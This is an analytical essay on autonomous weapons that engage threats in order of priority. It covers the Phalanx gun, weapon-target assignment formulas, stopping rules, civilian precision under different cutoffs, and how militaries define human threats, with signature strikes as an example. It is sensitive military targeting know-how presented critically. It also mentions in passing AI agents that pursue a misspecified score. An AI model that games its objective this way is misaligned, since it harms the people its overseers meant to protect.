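# Autonomous weapons that engage threats in order of priority, and the risk of an unbounded definition of "threat"

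## How a weapon ranks threats and engages them in order

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and engages them, meaning it applies force to them, without further human intervention. Such weapons predate the public debate about "killer robots". Ships have carried guns that shoot down incoming missiles on their own since 1980, and land mines, which crudely meet the same definition, are much older. More elaborate systems often face several targets at once, so their software gives each detected object a threat value, a number that represents how dangerous it is, and the weapon engages the object with the highest value first.

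When two missiles are incoming and there are ten seconds to respond, it makes sense to engage the more dangerous one first. But after each engagement, the weapon moves to the next target on its list until none remain. Whether this is a concern depends on what can be added to the list and what can end the sequence early.

### One pass through the cycle

The Phalanx is a rapid-fire 20-millimetre gun with its own radar, mounted on warships. The U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) dates the first installation to 1980, aboard the USS Coral Sea. The gun is a last resort against anti-ship missiles and aircraft that have got through the fleet's other defences. By then impact may be seconds away, and *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) explains that the gun is automated because it has to respond faster than a human can. An older U.S. Department of Defense description, *Phalanx Close-In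 Weapons System*, says the gun does by itself the jobs usually split among separate systems, including search, detection, threat evaluation, firing, kill assessment and cease fire.

It is harder to find out how the gun scores what its radar picks up. These public descriptions only name the steps, and Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, note that the inner workings of such systems are typically secret. But their review of air-defence software describes the general pattern, and one pass through it on a ship would go roughly as follows.

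The radar detects an object, and software combines successive detections into a "track" with a position, a speed and a heading. The software then classifies the track as a missile, an aircraft or something else, and assigns it a threat value. *A survivability-based testbed for comparing threat evaluation algorithms* (Johansson and Falkman, 2008) bases this value on the target's inferred capability and intent to do damage, with inputs such as the point at which the object will pass closest. Intent is harder to assess than capability because no sensor measures it. The software has to infer it from behaviour such as heading, speed and altitude, and Roux and van Vuuren concede that the judgement is often very subjective.

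Once every track has a threat value, the software ranks the tracks and matches weapons to them. With several weapons and many targets, this matching becomes the weapon-target assignment problem, which is to divide the available shots among the targets so that the total threat value of those that survive is as low as possible on average. Some systems solve it for all the targets together. Others go threat by threat, as Roux and van Vuuren describe, assigning the best weapon to the most dangerous target, then moving to the next most dangerous, and so on down the list.

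The Phalanx then fires, at 4,500 rounds a minute against a missile, and checks whether the target is still flying. If so, it fires another burst; otherwise it moves to the next track and repeats the cycle. Its magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of fire at that rate. This limit is a stopping rule, meaning any condition that ends the sequence of engagements before the list is empty. It is a poor one because it stops the gun at an arbitrary point, regardless of what remains on the list.

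The crew can stop the weapon sooner. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) uses a common shorthand for the operator's role. A person is "in the loop" if the machine stops and waits for human input, "on the loop" if the machine runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defences that had an "on the loop" mode. Newer Phalanx models also have control stations where operators can visually track and identify a target before the gun engages it, according to the manufacturer RTX's web page *Last line of defense*. It is unclear how much a watching crew can do in the last few seconds before impact.

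### What people decide and what the machine finds

*Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, distinguishes weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from those that apply force to a "what". An artillery crew picks a place and a time, and the shell hits whatever is there, whereas a Phalanx crew picks a kind of thing to hit. Weapons of the second sort need a target profile, the set of sensed features, such as shape, heat or speed, that the weapon treats as marking a target. People write the profile and switch the weapon on, and the weapon then finds the objects that match.

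So a human does make the decision to attack, but only in general terms and in advance. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that this decision always belongs to a human being. But the person who activates the weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where.

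A profile can also cover more than its designers intended. Article 36 gives the example of land mines. A mine meant for people might go off under any weight above 10 kilograms, which would include most children and many animals. A mine meant for vehicles might need more than 150 kilograms, so most people could step on it without setting it off. The useful measure here is precision, the share of the people and objects selected that belong to the intended class. Precision depends on the place as much as on the profile. A weapon that homes on the heat of vehicle engines could be very precise against a lone tank column on an empty plain. Article 36 points out that the same weapon could seriously harm civilians where civilian and military vehicles mix.

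Governments have had trouble agreeing on which weapons the word "autonomous" covers. Scharre and Horowitz argued in 2015 that a definition that included large numbers of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong, because it missed what people feared about future ones. The ICRC counts mines and close-in guns like the Phalanx as autonomous. The US Department of Defense's definition also covers both, and it includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) criticises the US definition as too broad for most debates, because it puts missile interceptors and land mines under one heading. That breadth does little harm when the question is when a sequence of engagements ends, because the question arises for all of these weapons, though the answer differs between them.

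A United Nations group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons has moved towards the broad reading. Under its *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention still falls within the characterisation even if a human operator sets the target's parameters. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text in September 2026. Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair read an understanding into the record (preserved in an automatic United Nations transcript). Under this understanding, planners who pick out a particular formation have themselves determined the group of targets, but if they only name a class and the system determines which objects in that class to engage, the weapon remains within the characterisation.

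A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets, but people decide whether to strike. It may rank targets in the same way as an autonomous weapon. Roux and van Vuuren observe that naval systems of this type often run fully automatically, while in ground-based air defence the software gives its priorities to an operator who controls the fire. The label therefore depends on whether a person or the software acts on the list, not on the list's quality. An operator who approves every entry without checking it does little to improve the list.

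### Ranking and eligibility

Ranking determines the order in which a weapon engages objects, while eligibility determines which objects it may engage at all. People confuse the two, perhaps because a high rank suggests that an object is dangerous. But any group of objects can be ranked, whether they are fishing boats or missiles, so ranking first doesn't show that an object is dangerous.

Something other than the ranking must therefore determine which targets are eligible for engagement. It can be a threshold score below which the system does not engage a target, whatever its rank, or a filter that keeps some objects off the list. It can also be a separate decision after the ranking. In *Evaluating the Performance of TEWA Systems*, a study of air-defence software, the defenders first rank the targets and then decide whether to allocate any firing units to them.

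Filters differ in how they treat objects that have not been identified, which matters a great deal for bystanders. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes American autonomous weapons that compare what they detect with a library of approved targets and do not attack anything outside it. In the air-defence systems that Roux and van Vuuren review, the software evaluates every aircraft that another system has classified as hostile, near hostile or unknown, so an unidentified aircraft stays on the list of possible threats.

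The unknown aircraft gets a score, but that does not yet permit anyone to fire at it. The assignment of weapons still has to comply with the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may shoot. There is a decent reason to score unknown aircraft, since an attacker is unlikely to help the defenders identify him. But a system that scores whatever nobody has ruled out depends heavily on the later checks. If someone removes those checks, or the crew has no time for them, the ranking alone determines what the weapon engages.

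### Who and what the law protects

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, lets parties attack combatants and military objectives but forbids them to attack civilians and civilian objects. A person's protection can change within seconds. Civilians lose it only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and combatants gain it when they become *hors de combat*, which means out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture.

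Under the test the ICRC sets out, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Some objects, such as warships and missiles, are military by nature. Others qualify only through their present use, their purpose or their location. A hotel that houses troops is a military objective by use, but normally becomes a civilian object again once they leave. A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross may qualify by purpose, which an attacker can establish only by working out what the enemy intends.

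A target profile works far better for some of these categories than for others. A submarine's sound identifies it at all times. A utility truck full of soldiers, however, has the same shape and heat as one full of fleeing families, and the ICRC warns that a weapon meant for the first carries a high risk of striking the second. It also says that a soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may produce much the same sensor data as one who is about to shoulder his. The duty to verify targets before an attack exists because such cases are common. At present, militaries typically use autonomous weapons under supervision against objects that are military by nature, generally where civilians are absent.

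These legal categories do not measure danger, so even a well-computed threat value does not settle legal status. A sleeping soldier may be a lawful target despite threatening nobody at that moment. A frightened civilian who drives fast towards a checkpoint may look like a serious threat and still have full protection.

### Three conditions for engaging everyone

The claim examined here is that a weapon engaging threats in order of priority would continue until it had engaged everyone present. This claim combines three conditions that should be considered separately.

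1. Nothing stops the sequence. There is no engagement threshold, no limit on time or number, and no person who steps in.
2. The class of threats is wide enough to take in bystanders.
3. The objective rewards removal. The system's score improves whenever a target disappears, whether or not anyone is safer as a result.

If the purpose is to protect a ship, the third condition describes a misspecified objective, which is a goal or score that can be met in ways its authors did not want. A missile that has veered off into the sea no longer matters to the crew, but destroying it would still raise a score that counts targets removed.

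Each condition can hold without the others. A Phalanx facing six missiles may well engage all six without a pause, and its crew would expect it to. Its target class is narrow, so it is meant to engage every target on the list. A land mine has a very wide target class, but it has no objective in any meaningful sense and can explode only once. Software in a simulator could earn a point for every drone it destroys, on a range that contains only drones, with ten shots a round. That objective rewards removing targets, but no bystander is at risk.

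The first two conditions would be sufficient in a weapon with a fixed program and enough ammunition, because it would need no goal beyond engaging the next entry on the list. The third condition matters in systems that plan or learn, because it makes every low-scoring person left alone count as a small shortfall. A system that optimises such a score could score higher if the class of threats were wider and it stopped later.

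Evidence for one condition is therefore not evidence for another. The mathematics of dividing shots among targets bears on the first condition. The accidents with the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems bear mainly on the second, because people and machines mistook friendly or civilian aircraft for enemies. Experiments in which AI agents pursue a score bear on the third, and can show it very clearly even when they involve no weapon and no definition of a threat.

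## Why a ranked list needs a stopping rule

The standard formula for the weapon-target assignment problem provides no reason to leave a listed target alone. This is deliberate, because the formula is meant for allocating a limited number of shots, on the assumption that the defender wants every listed target destroyed. That assumption is reasonable for incoming missiles, but it becomes dangerous when software applies the formula to an unvetted list and has shots to spare.

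### The standard formula

Manne (1958), in *A Target-Assignment Problem*, set out the original model. Kline, Ahner and Hill (2019), in *The weapon-target assignment problem*, surveyed the many variants that followed, and recent work still starts from Manne's version. In current notation, the defender chooses the numbers of shots that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

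Here $j$ labels the targets and $i$ the kinds of weapon. $V_j$ is the threat value of target $j$. $p_{ij}$ is the chance that one shot from weapon $i$ destroys target $j$, so $1-p_{ij}$ is the chance that the shot fails. The defender chooses only $x_{ij}$, the number of shots from weapon $i$ at target $j$. $\prod$ means "multiply together" and $\sum$ means "add up".

A target survives only if every shot at it fails. If the shots succeed or fail independently, multiplying their chances of failure gives the target's chance of survival. Multiplying that by $V_j$ gives the threat value expected to survive, and the formula adds this up over all targets. The only restriction is that the defender can't fire more shots of any kind than it has.

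If a missile has a threat value of 0.9 and each shot has an 80% chance of hitting it, the expected remaining threat is 0.18 after one shot, 0.036 after two and 0.0072 after three. Each shot reduces the threat by less than the one before, and the threat never reaches zero. The same is true of any target with a value above zero, as long as each shot might hit but isn't certain to. Unfired shots don't reduce the threat at all, so by this measure a defender with shots left always does better to fire them at something, and will eventually fire at the least threatening object on the list if the stock lasts.

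Some versions of the weapon-target assignment problem don't permit holding fire. The single-round model in *An Evaluation on Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Önel and Bozkaya, 2022) requires the defender to assign every weapon to a target. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) likewise requires each interceptor to go to exactly one target. In a version with several rounds, the defender fires, observes the result and fires again. Önel and Bozkaya describe this process as continuing until the defender has used all the weapons or destroyed all the targets, with no other stopping condition.

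*Weapon-Target Assignment for Air Defense of Naval Forces* (Arslan, 2024) tabulates the objectives used in the literature it reviews. The most common is minimising the surviving threat value, which appears in 18 articles, while six articles minimise the cost of firing. Arslan notes that two of those six also require a minimum probability of destroying the targets, so in those two, cost affects how the defender attacks the targets but not whether it does.

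Much of the field's effort has gone into computing good assignments quickly. The problem is very hard to solve exactly, and *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reported that no existing exact method could handle even 20 weapons against 20 targets. That may be part of why the contents of the list get so little attention. Önel and Bozkaya, for example, explicitly put the threat level out of scope.

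### Five tracks and ten shots

In an invented example, a defender faces five tracks with threat values of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02, and each shot has a 0.8 chance of destroying its target. The first three might be missiles and the last two might be fishing boats that the software hasn't ruled out.

A simple way to divide the shots is to give each one to the track that offers the largest expected reduction. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes an established algorithm of this kind and a new one based on the same idea. When all the shots are alike, as here, this simple rule gives the best possible plan. denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling were already looking for such plans in *On Optimum Target Assignments* (1959), a year after Manne.

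| Shot | Track it goes to | Expected reduction | Threat value expected to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First (0.9) | 0.720 | 1.150 |
| 2 | Second (0.6) | 0.480 | 0.670 |
| 3 | Third (0.3) | 0.240 | 0.430 |
| 4 | First | 0.144 | 0.286 |
| 5 | Second | 0.096 | 0.190 |
| 6 | Third | 0.048 | 0.142 |
| 7 | Fourth (0.05) | 0.040 | 0.102 |
| 8 | First | 0.029 | 0.073 |
| 9 | Second | 0.019 | 0.054 |
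| 10 | Fifth (0.02) | 0.016 | 0.038 |

The seventh shot goes to the fourth track, because firing once at a fishing boat now reduces the total more than firing a third time at a missile that is almost certainly destroyed already. The tenth goes to the fifth track. The boats became the best remaining use of a shot because the defender had dealt with everything else, not because anything about them had changed.

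The table assumes that the defender plans all ten shots in advance. Checking after each shot is good practice because it avoids firing again at a missile that has already been destroyed, but in this case it also brings the weapon to the bottom of the list sooner. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, shows that firing until a hit takes fewer than $1/p$ shots on average when the number of tries is limited. Without a limit, it takes exactly $1/p$ on average, which is 1.25 shots per track here. The defender would therefore destroy all three missiles with fewer than four shots on average, and the next shot would go to the first fishing boat.

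Now suppose that each shot carries a penalty of 0.05 on the same scale as the threat values. Norkin gives a version of the formula that adds a penalty for every shot to the surviving threat value, and Mammadov and colleagues use one too. The fifth shot is worth firing because it removes 0.096 of threat value, which is more than the penalty. The sixth would remove only 0.048, so the defender stops after five shots and never engages the last two tracks.

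The cost of a shot, 0.05, acts as an engagement threshold. A first shot at a track removes 0.8 times the track's threat value, which exceeds the cost only if that value is above 0.0625. Both boats are below 0.0625, and they would still be below it if the defender checked after every shot.

Another addition to the formula has the opposite effect. Norkin adds a minimum kill probability for each target that a defender must destroy with near certainty. If someone set that minimum at 95% for everything on the list, each of the five tracks would need two shots, including the boat with a value of 0.02. The requirement can be switched off for individual targets, but someone has to decide which ones.

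### A rank is not a threshold

In the example with a cost, an absolute number protected the boats. Their low rank alone would only have delayed an engagement.

Some relative scores are easy to mistake for absolute ones. Önel and Bozkaya compare several assignment strategies in a simulation with three targets, whose "threat degrees" are 0.17, 0.51 and 0.32. These add up to 1, as they would if each were the target's share of the total danger.

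Suppose a system computes its scores as shares of the total danger and is forbidden to engage anything below 0.4. At first only the target at 0.51 qualifies. Once it is gone, the system divides the danger between the two that remain, and their scores rise to about 0.65 and 0.35. The target at 0.65 now qualifies, although it has done nothing new. Once that target is gone too, the last one holds all the remaining danger and scores 1, the highest possible score, so the threshold doesn't prevent any of the three engagements.

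A quota has the same weakness, although it limits the total number of engagements. A weapon instructed to engage the ten highest-scoring objects will engage ten wherever there are at least ten, however low their scores.

So a threshold has to refer to something that doesn't change as the list gets shorter. A cost per shot in fixed units works, as long as the threat values are also in fixed units. If someone recalibrated the software and every value doubled, the boat's value would rise from 0.05 to 0.10. A shot at it would then be worth 0.08, more than the cost of 0.05, and the weapon would engage it.

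### Why the price of ammunition is the wrong brake for people

Against missiles and drones, it makes sense to consider the cost of a shot. A defender shouldn't spend an expensive interceptor on a cheap drone that is going to miss. Önel and Bozkaya also warn against depleting resources too fast, and a defender who expects a second wave has a reason to keep some in reserve. But these are reasons to save ammunition, and they would spare a bystander only by chance.

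One problem is that the price of a shot becomes a weaker restraint as weapons get cheaper. At a price of 0.01 per shot instead of 0.05, the fifth track in the example becomes worth a shot too, though it is no more dangerous than before. *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence* (Starý, Marek and Bilinová, 2026) uses generic prices of 1,000 to 10,000 euros for engaging a target with a close-in gun and 500,000 to 2 million euros for a long-range missile. If price were the only restraint, it would be a few hundred times weaker for the gun.

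Their simulation also shows that considering cost doesn't necessarily mean less shooting. It compared a rule that engages the closest threat first with a method that weighs the chance of interception, the time available and the cost efficiency of each pairing. The second method assigned slightly more interceptors (an average of 11.13 per run, against 10.67) and spent 1.1% more in total, but 8.9% less per expected kill. In that model, cost helps to decide which interceptor to use against which threat.

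A deeper problem is that the formula omits harm to bystanders. Mammadov and colleagues write that advanced assignment algorithms minimise collateral damage, but the objective they optimise has only two terms, the value of the surviving targets and the cost of the weapons. Such a formula would penalise shooting a civilian only by the cost of the weapon used.

If a confirmed fighter has a threat value of 1 and a civilian has a value of 0, the software gives a person with a 10% chance of being a fighter the weighted average, 0.1. A shot with a 0.8 chance of success would then remove an expected 0.08 of threat. This exceeds the 0.05 penalty for firing, so the formula favours shooting someone who is nine times as likely to be a civilian as a fighter. The same 0.1 could describe either a near-certain fighter who poses little danger or a probable civilian who would be very dangerous if they turned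 out to be a fighter.

A better brake would compare the benefit of being right with the harm of being wrong. Let $q$ be the chance that the person is a fighter, $B$ the benefit of a correct engagement and $H$ the harm of a wrong one. The expected benefit is $qB$ and the expected harm is $(1-q)H$. Engaging makes sense only if the benefit is the larger of the two, and rearranging that condition gives

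$$q > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

If a wrong engagement is as bad as a correct one is good, the weapon should engage only when the person is more likely than not to be a fighter. If a wrong engagement is nine times as bad, the probability must exceed 90%, and if it is nineteen times as bad, 95%. This calculation leaves out the price of ammunition, which is so small next to the value of a life that including it would hardly change the answer.

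This condition is a minimum, and meeting it doesn't make an attack right or lawful. Whoever chooses $B$ and $H$ also controls the result. If an official judged a correct engagement to be 99 times as important as a wrong one, the required chance would be only 1%. But IHL forbids attacks on civilians, however valuable the fighters among them may be. And $q$ has to be the chance that the person is a lawful target at that moment, so attacking a fighter who is hors de combat counts as harm.

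### Precision falls further down the list

The condition on $q$ applies to each person separately, which makes the bottom of the list much worse than the top. Another example, with invented numbers, shows how much worse.

Of 1,000 people in an area, 50 are fighters and 950 are civilians. Software gives each person a score. Scores within each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. Civilians average 0 and fighters average 2. The scorer is quite good, because a randomly chosen fighter would outscore a randomly chosen civilian about 92% of the time.

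The system selects everyone who scores above a cutoff. The last column gives the chance that a person who scores exactly at the cutoff is a fighter.

| Cutoff | Fighters selected | Civilians selected | Precision | Chance that a person at the cutoff is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 86% | 74% |
| 2 | 25 | 22 | 54% | 28% |
| 1 | 42 | 151 | 22% | 5% |
| 0 | 49 | 475 | 9% | 0.7% |

A commander who reviewed the first nine names on the list would find about eight fighters. But that cutoff, 2, misses 42 of the 50 fighters, so the commander would be tempted to lower it. Lowering it from 2 to 1 adds 17 fighters and 129 civilians to the list. Lowering it from 1 to 0 adds seven more fighters and 324 more civilians.

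This happens mostly because there are nineteen civilians for every fighter, so even a small fraction of the civilians is a lot of people. A better scorer would help near the top of the list but much less further down. If the fighters scored 4 on average instead of 2, a cutoff of 0 would still select 475 civilians, because the civilians' scores would not change.

Average precision can hide this. At a cutoff of 2, people near the cutoff have only a 28% chance of being fighters, but higher scorers raise the average to slightly more than half. That average seems to satisfy the condition for when harm and benefit are equal. If a wrong engagement is nineteen times as bad as a correct one is good, even a person with a score of 3 is well below the required 95% chance of being a fighter.

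As with target profiles, precision depends on where the weapon is used. With five fighters among the 1,000 people instead of 50, a cutoff of 2 would select two or three fighters and about 23 civilians, so precision would drop from 54% to roughly 10%. A test in the first area would therefore be a poor guide to precision in the second, even with identical software.

In an area with no fighters, the cutoff would still select about 23 civilians. A quota would do worse, because an instruction to select the 50 highest scores would select about 26 fighters and 24 civilians in the original area, and 50 civilians in an area with no fighters. An absolute cutoff is therefore safer than a rank, but using one still assumes that fighters are present.

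Success has a similar effect. Suppose the system has engaged everyone above 2 in the original area and then continues down to 1. That band contains the 17 fighters and 129 civilians from before, so only about 12% of the people in it are fighters. The early results came from the easy cases at the top, so they would have made the system look far more reliable than it is for the people in this band.

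### When shooting changes the scores

People who hear gunfire run, shout, crowd into doorways or drive away at speed. These reactions are likely to change some of the features used to calculate their threat scores, which this section has so far treated as fixed. A sudden movement, for example, can look like an attack.

Suppose the first shots make civilians run, and this raises all their scores by 1. With the cutoff still at 2, the system now selects 151 civilians instead of 22. If the fighters' scores don't change, precision falls from 54% to about 14%. If the fighters run too and gain the same point, the system selects 42 of them and precision is 22%, exactly as it would be with a cutoff of 1 in a calm crowd.

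If a second burst frightened people further and added another point to their scores, the unchanged cutoff would select 475 civilians, half of those present. (To keep the arithmetic simple, this ignores people already engaged.) Each round of engagements creates more targets for the next. A system like this could start with a narrow definition of a threat and still engage a large part of the crowd.

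Civilians might instead lie flat, hide or leave the area, which would lower their scores. Whether scores rise or fall depends on the place, the features and the people, and we can't tell which from the example. But the example does show that a calm crowd's behaviour is weak evidence of how a frightened crowd would behave, and a tester would normally have only the calm crowd to measure.

More frequent updates don't solve this. Arslan explains that in the version of the assignment problem that unfolds over time, some quantities may change and the software may need to revise its plan. Revising clearly helps when the change comes from the enemy, such as a missile turning towards the ship. But if a civilian's score rises because they are running, the software has no obvious way to tell whether they are running towards a fight or away from the weapon. It would treat the higher score as new evidence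 and revise the plan.

### Thresholds, zones and magazines

An air-defence engineer could reasonably object that no sensible system relies on the formula alone. Real systems also have engagement thresholds, defined zones, rules of engagement, supervising crews and limited ammunition, so it would be unfair to judge the weapon only by its formula.

The objection holds for air defence. In the simulation by Starý and colleagues, 20 threats face 15 interceptors, and the software assigns an interceptor to a threat only if it has the range and can arrive before the threat reaches its target. With the simple rule, the software assigned about 11 interceptors per run, leaving much of the list unengaged, and about 14 threats got through on average. Against a mass attack, a defender would want to engage every threat and is much more likely to have too few shots than too many.

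But a threshold, a zone and a magazine are all stopping rules. The objection amounts to the claim that real systems stop because somebody has added a reason to stop, which is consistent with the argument from the formula. The formula can't show how many deployed systems lack such rules, but it does show how much depends on the rules that are there. Those rules in turn depend on quite different things.

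A threshold on the score fails if the scores are relative, if recalibration shifts them, or if shooting changes the behaviour they measure. People can also lower the threshold when they want more targets, and commanders have reportedly done so.

A zone limit doesn't depend on the score. A weapon that can engage only inside a marked stretch of empty sea won't attack boats in a crowded harbour elsewhere, however badly its software misjudges them. Inside the zone, though, the limit doesn't separate fighters from bystanders, so its value depends on someone having checked who is there and on nobody else entering.

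Ammunition limits the damage a weapon can do, and for one gun the limit may be low. Each additional magazine raises it. The limit is also likely to matter less for small, cheap weapons used in large numbers, which make it easy to engage threats far down the list.

A limit on the number of engagements, or on how long the weapon stays active, seems underrated. It is a crude rule that will sometimes halt a weapon while real threats remain, which could be fatal on a warship under attack. But it still applies when the score is wrong. In the frightened-crowd example, a limit of ten engagements would cap the number of civilians hit at ten, whether the cutoff selected 22 of them or 475. No threshold on the score could guarantee that. Some legal and military proposals include such limits.

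A supervising operator can in principle catch what all the other rules miss, such as a white flag or a fleeing crowd. To do so, the operator needs time and a view of the scene that doesn't depend on the same faulty score.

Having several of these rules is much better than having one, but they may not fail independently. For example, a panicking crowd would push threat scores over the threshold and at the same time give the operator far more tracks than anyone could check.

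## The problem of defining a threat

A threshold protects bystanders only if the threat value measures the right thing. In air defence, the right things to measure are capability and intent, which *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, by Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues, also uses as the basis for its assessments. This works well for missiles, but the threat a person poses depends almost entirely on intent, and the usual ways of estimating intent don't work for people.

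### Capability and intent

Capability mostly follows from the target's type, so a crew that knows which missile is coming also knows roughly what it can do. Software has to infer intent from indirect signs, such as speed and heading. *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* (Hammond, 2017), a report for Australia's defence science agency, also lists whether the target has switched on its fire-control radar, how it answers an electronic "identify friend or foe" challenge, and whether its recent manoeuvres fit what the crew expects.

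Roux and van Vuuren (2008), in *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment*, turn some of these proxies into numbers. One of their threat values depends on how directly an aircraft is heading for the defended site. It is close to 1 if the aircraft is flying straight at the site and 0 if it is flying away. Simpler rules flag an aircraft that enters a prohibited zone or leaves a safety lane, and a wrong answer to the friend-or-foe challenge can be enough to class it as unknown or hostile. Attackers tend to behave in these ways, but an innocent pilot with a broken transponder may do so too.

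Hammond shows how the parts combine in a small example with illustrative numbers. A target has a 90% chance of being capable of an attack. If it is capable, it has a 70% chance of being hostile, and if it isn't, a 20% chance. A target that is both capable and hostile is certainly a threat. One that is hostile but not capable counts as a threat with probability 0.2, one that is capable but not hostile with probability 0.1, and one that is neither with probability 0. Weighting each case by how likely it is gives

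$$0.9 \times 0.7 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0 = 0.661$$

The first term contributes 0.63 of that total, so the answer depends heavily on the 70%, which no sensor can supply.

Experienced officers face the same difficulty. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, identified 18 cues that US Navy air-defence staff use, of which an aircraft's origin and its friend-or-foe signal mattered most. The staff first guessed the kind of aircraft, such as an airliner, and rated it as more threatening the further it departed from what they expected of that kind. Software built on these findings produced ratings that correlated at about 0.71 with those of 17 experienced staff, and it rated enemy aircraft higher than friendly ones. But agreement with officers is useful only to the extent that officers judge intent well, and they were wary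 of their own judgement. They told the researchers that threat was a fuzzy concept and that they preferred "high", "medium" or "low" to a number, because a number implied more precision than the ratings had.

### From missiles to people

A missile has one purpose and can't surrender, so identifying it is enough to establish intent. Aircraft are harder to judge, but airliners usually follow known lanes at known heights and carry transponders, so the defender can compare an unknown aircraft with a clear pattern of innocent behaviour.

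People don't carry transponders or travel in set lanes. Capability hardly distinguishes one person from another either, because almost any adult can fire a rifle, drive a car at a checkpoint or report a position by phone. In Hammond's calculation, the probability of capability would be close to 1 for nearly everyone, and the threat value would depend almost entirely on the guess about intent. Speed and heading do little to improve that guess. Someone may run towards soldiers to attack them, to get help for an injured child, or because the shooting is behind them.

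Hammond prefers Dempster-Shafer theory, which can represent ignorance. With no evidence either way, belief that a target is hostile and belief that it isn't can both be zero, which is better than inventing a probability. But ranking targets requires a single number for each, so the method's last step converts beliefs into probabilities, normally by dividing any unassigned belief equally among the possibilities. If the only possibilities are "hostile" and "not hostile", total ignorance becomes a 50% chance of hostility. That might be tolerable for an unidentified aircraft in a war zone, but it would be absurdly high for a stranger in a town.

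Armed forces have therefore defined human threats in other ways: by membership of an armed group, conduct, patterns of behaviour, location, and the mere ability to do harm.

### Membership of an armed group

Regular soldiers are lawful targets because of their status, unless they are hors de combat. Status is a practical test because an army of 10,000 has 10,000 members regardless of how the people around it behave, and uniforms usually make membership visible.

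Many armed groups have no uniform and include people who never fight. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) counts as members only those whose continuous function is to take a direct part in the fighting, which excludes people who only finance or recruit. The United States uses a broader test. Under either test, an attacker usually has to infer membership from a person's contacts and movements.

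An American drone strike in Yemen in November 2002 shows how such an inference can extend to people nobody has identified. The target was Abu Ali al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda planner. An analyst who had listened to tapes of his voice for years recognised it on a satellite phone call from a moving car. As Zenko recounts in *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, the missile also killed the five men travelling with him. Four were unknown Yemenis, and the fifth was an American citizen the CIA had not known was there. The evidence identifying al-Harithi was about as good as such evidence gets, but the others could be counted as members only because they were in his car. They may well have been militants, but Zenko points out that nobody can know this for certain.

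### Conduct and hostile intent

For civilians, the legal test is direct participation in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act qualifies only if it is likely to cause sufficiently serious harm, would cause that harm directly, and is intended to support one side against the other. This seems the most defensible way to define a human threat, because it depends on what a person is doing now and no longer applies once they stop.

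Soldiers can't always wait for a hostile act, though, so American rules of engagement also let them respond to "hostile intent". The standing rules of 2005 define this as the threat of imminent use of force, and add that "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. That standard is reasonable for a soldier who sees someone raise a rifle, but it again depends on what a person is about to do, which is hard for air-defence software to estimate.

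Colin Powell, later the US secretary of state, described how this worked in Vietnam in a memoir passage that Zenko quotes. If a helicopter crew spotted a peasant who looked remotely suspicious, the pilot would circle and fire in front of him. If the man moved, the crew took this as evidence of hostile intent and fired the next burst at him.

The warning burst served as a crude friend-or-foe challenge. How much the crew learned from the answer depends on a standard result in probability, Bayes' theorem, which can be written as

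$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{moves} \mid \text{fighter})}{P(\text{moves} \mid \text{farmer})}$$

The fraction compares how often fighters and farmers move when someone shoots near them. If nine in ten of each would move, the fraction is 1 and movement doesn't help distinguish them. So if one in twenty suspicious figures was a fighter before the burst, a man who runs still has a one-in-twenty chance of being one. Under their rule, the crew would still count his running as a sign of hostility.

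### Patterns of behaviour

In a signature strike, the attacker selects targets because their behaviour fits a pattern associated with militants, without knowing their names. Zenko traces the American policy to early 2008, when the Bush administration let operators strike convoys that looked like those of Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, provided they judged the risk to civilians low. That summer the administration loosened the standard for Pakistan further, to roughly whatever seemed reasonable. President Obama objected when he first learned what signature strikes were, but he let them continue in Pakistan and later approved them in Yemen.

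The case for them is that behaviour over a long period can be more informative than a name. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* reports that officials described days of drone surveillance before a strike, and that one said the targets' actions over time had made the threat obvious. Some patterns have few innocent explanations. One official's example from Yemen, where the rules were reportedly stricter, was a truck fitted out to attack the American embassy. An unnamed former military official claimed that the CIA killed most of the people on its list of named targets without knowing they were there, according to Common Dreams' *Drone War Doctrine We Still Know Nothing About* (2013). If that is true, the patterns did lead to militants, but the claim doesn't show how many people died in strikes that hit nobody on the list.

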